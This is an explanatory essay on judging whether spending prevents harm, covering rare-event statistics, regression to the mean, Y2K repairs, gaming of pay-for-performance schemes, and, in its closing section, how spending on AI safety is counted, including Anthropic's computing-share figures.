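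Wealth can bias the comparison the other way, as it can with preparedness scores, because countries that spend more on health also tend to have cleaner water, better food and more schooling.

In *Broader health coverage is good for the nation's health*, Moreno-Serra and Smith used data on many countries over several years to try to separate the effect of health spending on mortality from the effect of mortality on spending. They first estimated how much governments change their spending in response to changes in mortality. For this they used carbon dioxide emissions and deaths in armed conflict, which they assumed affect health budgets only through their effect on mortality. They then removed this response from the spending figures and used the remaining variation to estimate how spending affects mortality. They concluded that higher public health spending reduces both child and adult deaths,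 and that the effect on child deaths is larger in poorer countries.

The method depends on those two choices. A war can reduce a health budget directly, as well as through the deaths it causes, and statistical tests can't fully rule that out. The first step also suggested that need doesn't entirely explain the weak correlation, because spending generally responded little to mortality, although the response of government health spending to deaths of children under five was fairly large and close to statistical significance. The idea that money follows need probably explains differences between districts within a country, where a ministry can send nurses to the worst-affected places, better than differences between countries.

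The benefit of extra spending also seems to depend on a country's income. Rana, Alam and Gow (2018), in *Health expenditure, child and maternal mortality nexus*, studied 161 countries from 1995 to 2014 and found a stronger link between spending and health in low-income countries than in high-income ones. This may be because countries spend first on vaccines and midwives, and later on treatments that improve health less.

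### Half a billion dollars for Haiti

After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the American Red Cross raised about $500 million. Five years later, *How the Red Cross Raised Half a Billion Dollars for Haiti*, an investigation by ProPublica and NPR, found that the charity had built six permanent homes in the whole country. None were in Campeche, a poor hillside neighbourhood of Port-au-Prince where the charity had begun a project in late 2011 mainly to build hundreds of permanent homes.

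The charity replied that it had provided homes to more than 130,000 people. This figure included people who received temporary shelters or help with rent. The charity blamed its difficulties with building on disputes over land ownership and other obstacles. It also claimed to have helped 4.5 million Haitians in all, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Red Cross Criticized for Relief Efforts in Haiti* (2015).

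In *The Red Cross had $500 million in Haitian relief money*, Holley divides the money by the houses and gets about $83 million each, but concedes that the money "wasn't divvied up so neatly". The charity also ran health and water projects, so $83 million is not the actual cost of a house. The figure of 130,000 is not much better, because it counts someone in a temporary shelter the same as someone with a permanent house. Neither number measures how much illness or hardship the charity prevented, which could have been considerable even without new houses.

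The charity's own records were too poor to settle the matter. ProPublica later obtained internal assessments from 2012 of some of the health and water projects. The assessors concluded that the charity had failed to track its spending or oversee the projects, and did not know whether they had succeeded. Even complete accounts of the spending would not have shown whether those projects succeeded.

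### When a total is a useful forecast

A spending total predicts results best when the money buys one thing with a known price and a known effect. By GiveWell's figures, treating a child in Nigeria with malaria medicine for a season costs about $6, and one life is saved for every 500 children treated. If donors cut $3 million from that programme, about 500,000 children would go without the medicine and roughly 1,000 more people would probably die. This estimate could be well off, but it is good enough to justify advising a donor against the cut.

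We can't predict how a $3 million cut to "disaster spending" will affect harm without knowing whether it will fall on levees or on relief payments. The effect of a rise in a poor country's public health budget is easier to predict. It will probably reduce child deaths on average, but to judge whether her own ministry's increase will do so, an official needs to know what the money will buy and which districts will get it.

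## Can success be seen when disasters are rare?

A health ministry can check its spending against thousands of child deaths a year, but the flood town may wait decades for a single flood. Its council could choose the right outcome measure and still learn very little from it. Distinguishing a change in risk from chance requires enough events, and we can calculate roughly how many are needed.

### What a clean record can rule out

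Suppose a town has had no floods for n years. If the yearly chance of a flood is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly risk, and statisticians call it the rule of three. According to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, the Canadian statistician Hanley published the rule in 1983. The article warns surgeons not to assume that an operation is safe just because no patient has yet been harmed.

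By this rule, 30 dry years can't exclude a yearly risk of about 10 percent (9.5 percent by the exact formula). That is nearly five times the 2 percent risk the town faced before it built anything. Even if the embankments stopped every flood, the town would need about 150 dry years to rule out the old risk.

A council that mistook the upper bound for a best guess would put its expected annual loss at 10 percent of $500 million, or $50 million, and could justify spending five times as much as the original 2 percent risk warrants. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire when people use the bound in later calculations. They recommend combining the record with everything else that is known, which for the town means river gauges and floods in similar places. Thirty years without a flood should change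 an estimate based on that evidence only a little.

### How many floods it takes

Now suppose the council knows the old risk was exactly 2 percent and wants to test whether the embankments have halved it to 1 percent. It wants at most a 5 percent chance of declaring success if the embankments do nothing, and at least an 80 percent chance of noticing if they work.

The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, almost regardless of the average. The council's two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations, so it needs

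√(0.02n) − √(0.01n) = (1.645 + 0.842) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.243

The left side equals 0.0414 × √n, so √n is about 30 and n is about 900 years. An exact Poisson test requires slightly more, about 1,000 years. Over 975 years, for instance, the council would expect 19 or 20 floods at the old risk and about 10 at the new one. It would declare success if it counted 12 or fewer.

Assuming that the old risk is known makes success easier to detect. If the council had to estimate that risk from unprotected towns, it would need about 1,800 years of records from protected towns and as many from unprotected ones.

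The number of years matters only because it determines the number of floods. The same calculation works for any harm whose events occur independently at a known rate. Detecting smaller improvements takes far more events.

| Reduction in risk | Events expected without the programme |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 20 |
| 20% | about 140 |
| 10% | about 590 |

A hundred towns with similar embankments could supply 1,000 independent town-years in a decade if their floods were independent. If the correlation between any two towns' floods is ρ, then m towns give about as much information as m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred towns are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and collecting the same amount of information takes about 110 years instead of 10. Adding more towns hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent towns can never exceed 1/ρ,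 which here is ten. Looking for towns on different rivers would help more.

### Injury rates in construction

Minor injuries are much more common than floods, but a company's injury rate can still be a poor measure of safety. American firms report recordable injuries per 200,000 worker-hours, about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Recordable injuries are broadly those that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to judge managers. The rate misled executives at Texas City because it measured the wrong hazard. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, argue that it is usually too noisy for comparing companies or tracking their progress.

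They point out that a firm with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but the 95 percent range for its underlying rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries the next year, its reported rate doubles even though the underlying rate may not have changed. Chance could also easily explain the difference between larger firms, such as one with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours (a rate of 1.4) and one with 24 injuries in 6 million hours (a rate of 0.8). A company would need about 300 million worker-hours to justify reporting a rate of 1.0 to even one decimal place.

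Hallowell and colleagues also analysed about 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. Their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials, so they describe the rate as 96 to 98 percent random. Past rates became useful for prediction only with at least 100 months of data, and most companies change their safety programmes in that time. The rates also showed no association with deaths.

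The paper puts the dataset at 3.26 trillion worker-hours. This can hardly be right, since it would mean over 100 million full-time workers at ten companies. The ranges above don't depend on that total, but the findings from the company records deserve more caution.

Safety work can make a difference even when a company's injury rate varies at random. If good guards and training keep the company's true risk low and steady, nearly all the remaining variation in its injury rate will be chance.

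Hallowell and colleagues advise companies to report the rate as a range and to place little weight on short-term changes. They also advise against using it to compare contractors, reward managers or measure the effect of safety initiatives. Their advice on safety initiatives is too strong for the largest firms. A company that expects 100 injuries a year could detect a 20% fall in about 17 months, although it would still need a comparison group to show that its initiative caused the fall. The advice is sound for most firms, and so is the recommendation to assess the safety system itself frequently. *Alternatives to TRIR*, published by CSRA, the research alliance behind the study, lists later proposals of this kind, including assessments of the controls on high-energy hazards.

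### Why a blackspot improves by itself

Chance distorts results more when an authority uses last year's record to decide where to spend. Suppose a county has 1,000 equally dangerous road junctions, each averaging two crashes a year. The council puts cameras at every junction that had five or more crashes last year. Chance alone would produce about 53 such junctions, with an average of 5.4 crashes. The next year, those junctions would average two again, a fall of 63 percent, even if the cameras had no effect.

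This is regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an unusually bad one. Real blackspots are often more dangerous than other roads, so the effect is usually smaller than in the example, but it makes any programme that starts after a bad year look more effective than it is.

Researchers can correct for a "before" crash count that was high by chance. A method called empirical Bayes replaces it with a weighted average of the site's count and the number of crashes expected on similar roads with similar traffic. If a junction had five crashes, similar junctions average two, and the weights are equal, the adjusted figure is 3.5. A fall to three crashes is then an improvement of 14 percent rather than 40 percent.

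Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, applied the method to 62 British speed cameras. Fatal and serious accidents within 500 metres of the cameras fell by 34 percent, but the cameras accounted for only 11 percentage points of this, and the uncertainty range included no effect. By subtraction, regression to the mean accounted for about 18 points and the national trend for 5. The correction made little difference for all injury accidents, which fell by 26 percent, with an estimated camera effect of 25 percent. That effect includes 5 points from traffic moving to other roads, where it may have caused other accidents.

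The size of the correction also varies between regions. *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership, 2025) describes research by Newcastle University statisticians on 56 mobile camera sites in Northumbria, where casualties fell by 32 percent but the cameras accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. At 22 sites in North Yorkshire, the raw fall was 28 percent and the corrected one 20 percent. The statisticians' newest study, of 50 sites in York and North Yorkshire, puts the corrected reduction at 36 percent. Cameras probably do reduce casualties, but a simple before-and-after count can't show by how much. Official statistics have nevertheless relied on such counts. Transport Scotland acknowledged that its annual comparisons, covering more than 400 camera sites, had made no allowance for trend or regression to the mean.

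### The year-2000 repairs

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent years finding and fixing them, at a cost of about $100 billion in the United States and perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted hundreds of faults but no serious disruption, and judged the spending justified. The economist Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of it was wasted.

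A quiet January fits both views, so the argument depends on comparing those who prepared thoroughly with those who did less. Quiggin points to Italy, which started late and did much less, and to small firms that had made few repairs, neither of which suffered much. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that in September 1999 the Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in Italy, Russia and China. That failed forecast is good evidence for the sceptics, because the committee made it in advance and used similar fears to justify the American spending.

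Italy did spend money on preparing its computers, however. Thomas (2017), who had led Deloitte's year-2000 consulting work, cites estimates in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* of spending per telephone line in 1999, a rough substitute for spending per computer. The United States spent $195, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Late starters also benefited from work that others had already paid for. Suppliers had corrected their products, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait and do the same. That is a fair question for one country, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to develop the tools first.

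Tests on unrepaired systems come closer to showing what would have happened without the repairs. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at an assembly plant, the security system let nobody in or out. The tests found real faults but don't show how much harm those faults would have done. Quiggin would have repaired the critical systems in advance and the others when they failed. Chrysler could presumably have opened its doors within the day.

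Fixing systems only after they fail works badly when nobody notices the failure. Thomas describes a laboratory computer system, used in nine British hospitals, that miscalculated women's ages from January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further testing.

Quiggin also argued that the experience of 1999 should have settled the matter. Consultants had expected 35 percent of failures to occur that year, but no critical system had reportedly failed, so the best estimate for 2000 was zero. By the rule of three, however, a count of zero is compatible with up to three expected critical failures in 1999, and therefore with nearly six in 2000. Even that figure assumes that systems fail independently, whereas people feared that many would fail together.

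Defenders of the Y2K spending can infer that the repairs prevented many real failures, but not that $100 billion was the right amount. *Y2K aftermath* (Guenier, 2000) compares the spending to fire insurance, which isn't wasted just because the house doesn't burn down. A homeowner can still pay too much for insurance, though. Sceptics can infer that the last part of the American spending probably bought little, but that doesn't mean it would have been safe to do nothing. Some of the excess was probably spent on embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and machinery. Late in 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, not the 2 to 3 percent projected about a year earlier, but the lower figure was known only because the chips had been tested.

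Governments made little effort to learn more. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), a House subcommittee decided that more than $8 billion of federal spending had not been wasted. It used companies' own spending, which is also an input, as an indication that the money was needed.

### Near misses

When disasters are too rare to count, people often count near misses instead, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If one such event in a hundred ends in disaster, there are about a hundred times as many near misses to count.

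Minor injuries can be used to judge the risk of disaster only if the ratio between the two stays roughly constant. Safety managers have long assumed fixed ratios between minor injuries, serious injuries and deaths, but Hallowell and colleagues found no sign that injury rates and deaths moved together. A near miss is better evidence when it is a step towards the disaster itself. For example, a river rising to within a few centimetres of the top of an embankment is evidence about the flood risk, but a council worker's sprained ankle is not.

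Changes in reporting can also distort counts of near misses. Suppose a factory has 100 near misses a year and workers report 20 percent of them. A new manager improves the machinery, which cuts near misses to 60, and encourages people to speak up, which raises the reporting rate to 50 percent. Reports rise from 20 to 30 even though the factory has become safer. A manager who discouraged reporting could make reports fall even as the factory became more dangerous. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness.

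The year-2000 repairs show how much can go unreported. Quiggin quotes a White House council's finding that over 70 percent of companies had experienced date faults before the rollover, and that the public knew about almost none of them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many in those countries. Automatic records, such as river gauges and alarm logs, avoid most of this problem. Where people do the reporting, an auditor can check a random sample of shifts to estimate how many near misses they leave out. A company should do this both before and after any campaign to encourage reporting.

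### Which programmes have enough events

The figure of about 20 expected events is a quick test of whether a programme can show that it has halved a harm. The rates below are illustrative, and each row assumes independent events and a known baseline.

| Programme | Harmful events a year without it | Time to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria medicine in a region with many child deaths | 1,000 | about a week |
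| Blade guards at a sawmill | 12 | under 2 years |
| Embankments in 100 towns on separate rivers | 2 | about 10 years |
| Safety training at a firm of 100 people | 1 | about 20 years |
| Embankments in one town | 0.02 | about 1,000 years |
| Preparation for a pandemic expected once a century | 0.01 | about 2,000 years |

A week is too short to judge a malaria programme, because a dry spell could also halve the number of deaths. But malaria deaths are frequent enough that chance is a minor problem, so evaluators can focus on finding a good control group. Measuring outcomes therefore suits malaria medicine, vaccination, road safety across a region and injury prevention in large firms. It can work for flood defences if governments pool records from many separate rivers and wait a decade or more. Floods in a single town, refinery explosions and pandemics are too rare for outcomes to guide decisions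 in time.

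## What happens when a measure decides who gets paid?

Health ministries record enough vaccinations each year that luck hardly affects the total. The total can still mislead if a clinic or a government earns money for each vaccination, because the people reporting it then gain from a higher number. They might exaggerate the number, or they might actually give more vaccinations by neglecting work that nobody counts, in which case an auditor checking the figures would find nothing wrong.

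### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law comes from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary targets. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he made it at a 1975 conference called by the Reserve Bank of Australia. He suggested that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularity may be real but depends heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

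Suppose a town's engineers inspect its flood pumps whenever they doubt them, and frequently inspected pumps rarely fail. The council notices this and starts paying $50 per inspection. The engineers now do many quick inspections of pumps they already know are fine, so the number of inspections no longer shows which pumps will work. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart's law" more broadly, for cases where people push a useful metric past the point where doing so helps, including cases where it does harm.

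Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the work it is supposed to monitor. In an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, contractors whose pay depended on how much their pupils' test scores rose taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. The scores became poor evidence of learning, and the pupils lost time they could have spent learning something else.

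### A bonus for one of two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show how a bonus can do harm even when nobody lies. Imagine a flood manager who divides her time between building new embankments, which the council can measure, and looking for weak spots in old ones, which it can't. Her pay is

pay = a + b × (measured effort + noise)

where a is a fixed salary, b is the bonus rate, and the noise is luck, such as the weather. Both tasks tire her equally, so her effort costs her the same however she divides it. An extra hour of building earns her b, and an extra hour of inspection earns her nothing. If b is at all above zero, she gains by moving every hour from inspection to building, so even a tiny bonus ends the inspections.

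Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work for a fixed wage. Without a bonus, the manager might work 40 hours a week. She would have no reason to prefer either task, so she might spend 10 of those hours on inspection because the council asked her to. With a bonus, she might work 50 hours and inspect nothing. If one undetected weak spot can make the whole embankment useless, the council is paying more for less protection. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the result is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is better than any bonus of this form.

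The result is less extreme if the manager tires of building or takes some pride in inspection. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, and who still does some of both tasks, their more general formula for the best bonus simplifies to

b = Vₘ − s × Vᵤ

Here Vₘ is the value of an extra hour of measured work, Vᵤ is the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work, and s is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. If building is worth $100 an hour, inspection is worth $120, and each extra hour of building displaces half an hour of inspection, the best bonus is $40 an hour. If it displaces 0.9 hours, the formula gives −$8, so the council shouldn't pay a bonus. If building makes inspection easier, perhaps because digging exposes weak spots, s is negative and the bonus should be more than $100 an hour.

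The council therefore needs to know what its manager would stop doing, which is hard to find out because nobody measures it.

### Twenty dollars per child

In the early 2000s Gavi, an international alliance that helps poor countries vaccinate children, began paying governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. A child counted as vaccinated after three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared the official reports with household surveys.

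In the 51 countries that received payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional children immunized, but surveys implied 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid $290 million. At $20 per child, payments based on the surveys would have been about $150 million. University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) reports that six countries overstated their gains by a factor of four and another ten by a factor of more than two, while eight understated them. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100 percent and survey coverage was about 50 percent.

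Gavi replied that household surveys tend to give lower figures than official counts, perhaps because they rely on mothers to remember their children's vaccinations. It had chosen official counts because it needed timely figures and wanted to strengthen governments' record-keeping. It pointed out that the study had found no misuse of funds, but it suspended further payments while a task team investigated.

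Poor memory could explain a steady gap between surveys and official counts, but not why the gap grew when payments began. Lim and colleagues found this growth after controlling for differences between countries and for changes over time. Fan and McQueston (2014) report in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* that later research reached a similar conclusion. None of this proves fraud. Lim suggested that clinics might keep poor records, or that health workers might feel pressure to meet supervisors' targets.

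The scheme may still have been good value. Gavi paid about $39 for each additional vaccinated child in the survey figures, which would be cheap if the payments caused the increase. The comparison can't show whether they did, because coverage might have risen anyway.

### Clinics in Rwanda

Rwanda checked its clinics' claims much more carefully. From 2006 the government paid clinics for 14 maternal and child health services and adjusted the payments for quality of care, so a clinic with a quality score of 0.8 received 80 percent of the full amount. Auditors arrived unannounced on a random day every three months to compare each clinic's reports with its records. When the health ministry interviewed about 1,000 patients in 2008, it found that less than 5 percent of reports were false.

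Basinga, Gertler and colleagues (2011), in *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda*, compared 80 clinics that started the scheme early with 86 that started about two years later. Until they joined, the later clinics received the same average amount of extra money without conditions. A spending total would therefore have shown no difference between the groups, and any difference in results should come from the incentive.

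| Service | Payment | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Birth at the clinic | $4.59 | Up 23% |
| Preventive visit, child under 2 | $0.18, plus $1.83 for referring a malnourished child | Up 56% |
| Preventive visit, child aged 2 to 4 | Same as above | Up 132% |
| Four prenatal visits | $0.37 | No clear change |
| Full course of childhood vaccines | $0.92 | No clear change |

Clinics did more of what paid well and took little effort. A nurse can encourage a pregnant woman who is already at the clinic to give birth there. To get a woman to come for four prenatal visits, the nurse has to find her early in her pregnancy, and the 37-cent payment was probably too small to justify that effort. Vaccination had less room to improve because a national campaign was raising rates everywhere.

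The quality of prenatal care also improved. Gertler and Vermeersch estimate in *Using Performance Incentives to Improve Health Outcomes* that the incentives closed a fifth of the gap between what staff knew they should do and what they did.

The trial has some weaknesses. The government redrew district boundaries just before it began, and the researchers had to switch eight districts between the groups, although the groups still looked similar at the start. The 2011 analysis doesn't cover effects on mothers' or children's health. It includes only services that the scheme rewarded, so it doesn't show whether nurses neglected other services, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

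### Bonuses for British doctors

The United Kingdom's scheme for family doctors, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, provides evidence on unpaid work and on deaths. When it began in 2004, it had more than 150 indicators and supplied 20 to 25 percent of general practices' income. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* and compared recorded quality with what earlier trends would have predicted.

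| Indicators | Median change after 1 year | Median change after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus introduced | +6.1 points | +0.7 points |
| Bonus withdrawn | −10.7 points | −12.8 points |
| Never had a bonus | 0.0 points | −1.9 points |

By the third year, the early gains over the existing trend had mostly faded. Among simple tasks that never carried a bonus, quality was 4.3 points below trend after three years. The two-task model predicts this, but the figure covers only nine indicators. Ho and colleagues also caution that changes in care are hard to separate from changes in record-keeping. For example, a doctor may still check patients' feet after the bonus ends but stop recording it.

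Death rates depend much less on how doctors fill in their records. *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality* (Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the scheme had reduced them. It compared the United Kingdom with a "synthetic" version built from 27 high-income countries without such a scheme, as Laurel Thomas of the University of Michigan describes in *Incentives paid to UK doctors to improve health care have little impact* (2016). Deaths in the real United Kingdom fell modestly relative to the synthetic one, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

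The bonuses may still have saved lives, since better care for diabetes or high blood pressure may take many years to prevent deaths. But the lack of a clear effect from such a large, nationwide scheme is disappointing. A review by Forbes, Marchand and colleagues also found no clear effect on mortality, and no evidence that the scheme influenced patients' experience or the coordination of their care.

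### Injuries that nobody reports

An injury rate is easy to manipulate because workers can choose not to report injuries. If each member of a crew of 20 gets $100 for a month without a recorded injury, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs his colleagues $1,900, so he may well strap it up and say nothing.

Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 1,000 apprentice carpenters for *Safety, incentives, and the reporting of work-related injuries among union carpenters*. More than 30 percent said workers at their site rarely or almost never reported injuries. Reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined people for getting hurt, but safety incentive programmes made little difference. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against punishing injuries than against paying bonuses for avoiding them. It relied on the carpenters' own accounts, but official records could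 hardly have revealed unreported injuries.

### Gaming a budget

A government can relabel a $100 million payment much more easily than it can invent one, though the difficulty of inventing one is a fair argument for counting money. Rich countries have promised poorer ones money for adapting to climate change, and officials in the donor governments decide which of their own projects count. A donor that is behind on its promise can catch up by tagging more projects as adaptation.

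The aid charity CARE reassessed 112 such projects for *Climate Adaptation Finance* (2021) and concluded that donors had overstated the adaptation money by 42 percent. CARE campaigns for more adaptation finance, so it had a reason to find a shortfall, and deciding how much of a road or bridge counts as adaptation takes judgement. Even so, a gap that large suggests that donors' totals need an outside check.

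Charities face similar pressure on overhead, the share of their budget spent on administration and fundraising. Many donors treat a low share as a sign of efficiency. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) cites research in which more than a third of American charities with at least $50,000 in private donations reported no fundraising costs. Most of them were probably misreporting, since raising that much money almost always costs something.

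Charities can also lower the ratio by actually cutting overhead, which may be worse. Suppose a charity delivers malaria nets on a budget of $1 million, including $50,000 for someone to check whether families use them. If it cuts that job and buys more nets, its overhead falls by five percentage points. It will look more efficient to donors, but it won't find out if half the nets are sitting in a warehouse.

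### Relying on judgement

Some scholars conclude that where managers can't observe the important results, they should rely less on numbers and more on experienced people. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's work and whether they can observe its results. In what he called coping agencies, managers can observe neither very well. In a school, for example, a head teacher can't watch every lesson or separate a teacher's influence from a family's. If she manages by numbers anyway, her staff will focus on whatever she can count.

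In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the historian Jerry Muller argues that measurement works well when professionals use it to examine and improve their own work. He objects to using metrics in place of judgement and tying them to pay. A surgeon may avoid the sickest patients if her published death rate affects her career, but she has less reason to if she discusses the same figures privately with colleagues.

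But unmeasured judgement can be badly wrong too, and nobody may notice. The hospital pathologist in Donabedian's example was using professional judgement when he reported a condition far more often than it occurred. Experts may also favour their friends or the methods they trained in, and an agency that asks to be judged by its own experts is asking to assess itself. Wilson and Muller are right that a bad number can be worse than none, but their argument supports judgement only when outsiders sometimes check it.

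### Making a reward safer

The simplest protection is to have someone else collect the data. A post from the Center for Global Development points out that schools get more teachers and money if they report more pupils, while parents gain nothing by exaggerating. A survey of parents is therefore more trustworthy than the schools' own figures. The World Health Organization and UNICEF defended their vaccination estimates against Lim's criticism, but *Measurement of immunisation coverage* (Burton, Neil and colleagues, 2009), written by their staff, agrees that governments should periodically check routine counts with surveys.

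Surveys are slow and fairly imprecise. A random sample of 400 children gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to expose a country that reports 100 percent coverage when it has reached only 50 percent, but too imprecise to set a payment for an annual gain of 2 points. A funder could base payments on routine counts and adjust later payments when a survey gives a different figure.

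Random audits are quicker, and they can deter false claims while checking only a few. If a false claim earns $20 and auditors check 5 percent of claims, cheating loses money on average when getting caught costs more than $400, since 5 percent of $400 is $20. This assumes that auditors recognise the false claims they check. Auditors who only compare a clinic's report with its records will miss a nurse who falsified both, which is why Rwanda's interviews with patients were valuable.

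Surveys and audits won't catch the flood manager who has stopped inspecting, because her figures are correct. The council could add a second measure, such as the number of weak spots an outside engineer finds. More measures make neglect harder, as Rwanda's quality score did, but each one costs money to collect. Running the Rwandan scheme cost an estimated 30 cents per person a year, or 0.8 percent of health spending. The British scheme had over 150 indicators and still had no clear effect on deaths.

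A measure is more likely to stay reliable once pay depends on it if the people who gain from it don't collect the data, and if doing the work is the easiest way to improve the result. An unannounced pump test meets both conditions reasonably well. A count of deaths can too, if independent registrars record them and deaths are common enough for a bonus to reward skill rather than luck. Spending figures are good evidence that money left the account but poor evidence of what it was for. Advance estimates of risk reduction are probably the least reliable, because an analyst whose client gets paid for a larger estimate can choose more favourable inputs without stating anything false.

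Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports weaker incentives when important work goes unmeasured. Removing an existing reward has its own drawbacks, however. Recorded quality fell in Britain when bonuses ended, and at the Texas City refinery the completion rate for safety follow-ups dropped after BP took it out of the bonus formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The town could pay a contractor by the metre to build embankments and employ an inspector on a fixed salary to look for weak spots.

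## How much is spent on AI safety, and how it is counted

AI safety work aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Some of this work also improves the product, so a company can often defend more than one decision about which research to count as safety. It has much the same freedom as a donor government deciding whether to tag a bridge as climate adaptation.

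There is no reliable total for spending on AI safety. Charitable funders, governments and companies pay for safety work, but they publish figures for different periods and count different things. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, leave the biggest gap because they disclose little about their safety spending.

### Grants and government institutes

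Charitable grants are the easiest spending to count, because funders often publish them individually. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing the most extreme AI risks in 2020. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered $40 million in a single call for proposals on technical safety research. The first figure is a rough estimate of a year's spending and the second is what one funder planned to give, so the two can't be compared to measure how fast the field grew.

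Most of the safety money that governments announce is for institutes that test advanced models. In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million to a taskforce that later became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In 2024 Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its own institute. Counting the whole Canadian sum as 2024 spending would overstate a typical year's spending fivefold. Institute budgets also leave out safety research that governments fund through universities.

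Adding grants to government spending can count some dollars twice. For example, Open Philanthropy helped pay for a US National Science Foundation programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, so the same money could be counted as both a grant and government spending.

### One week at Anthropic

Training and testing AI models takes huge numbers of chips, so companies often describe their priorities as shares of computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the company divides its computing power. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety. The share was 12 percent for research carried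 out by AI itself. If work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. The company called both figures conservative.

The two percentages overlap, so they shouldn't be added. If AI-driven research used a quarter of all research computing, and safety took 12 percent of that quarter and 6 percent of the total, safety would take 4 percent of the rest.

The sample week ran from 13 to 20 July, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One week is a short sample because large training runs start and stop. When one ends, the total falls, so the safety share rises even if nobody does more safety research.

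Measuring safety spending as a share of computing also leaves out much of the effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour may use almost no computing power. Her salary is safety spending, but that measure would not count it.

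Press reports have described the measure imprecisely. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is only one kind of safety work, and Anthropic's percentages apply to research computing, which excludes the computing that serves customers.

Anthropic produced the figures itself. It plans to have measures like these monitored by outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, who would have nearly the same access as its staff.

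### What the prospectus adds

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose much about their finances, but the draft prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing gave no dollar figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers.

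Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that an amendment a week later filled in most of the missing financial information, including $895.4 billion of contractual obligations. The draft did not state safety spending, and it is still unconfirmed whether the public version does.

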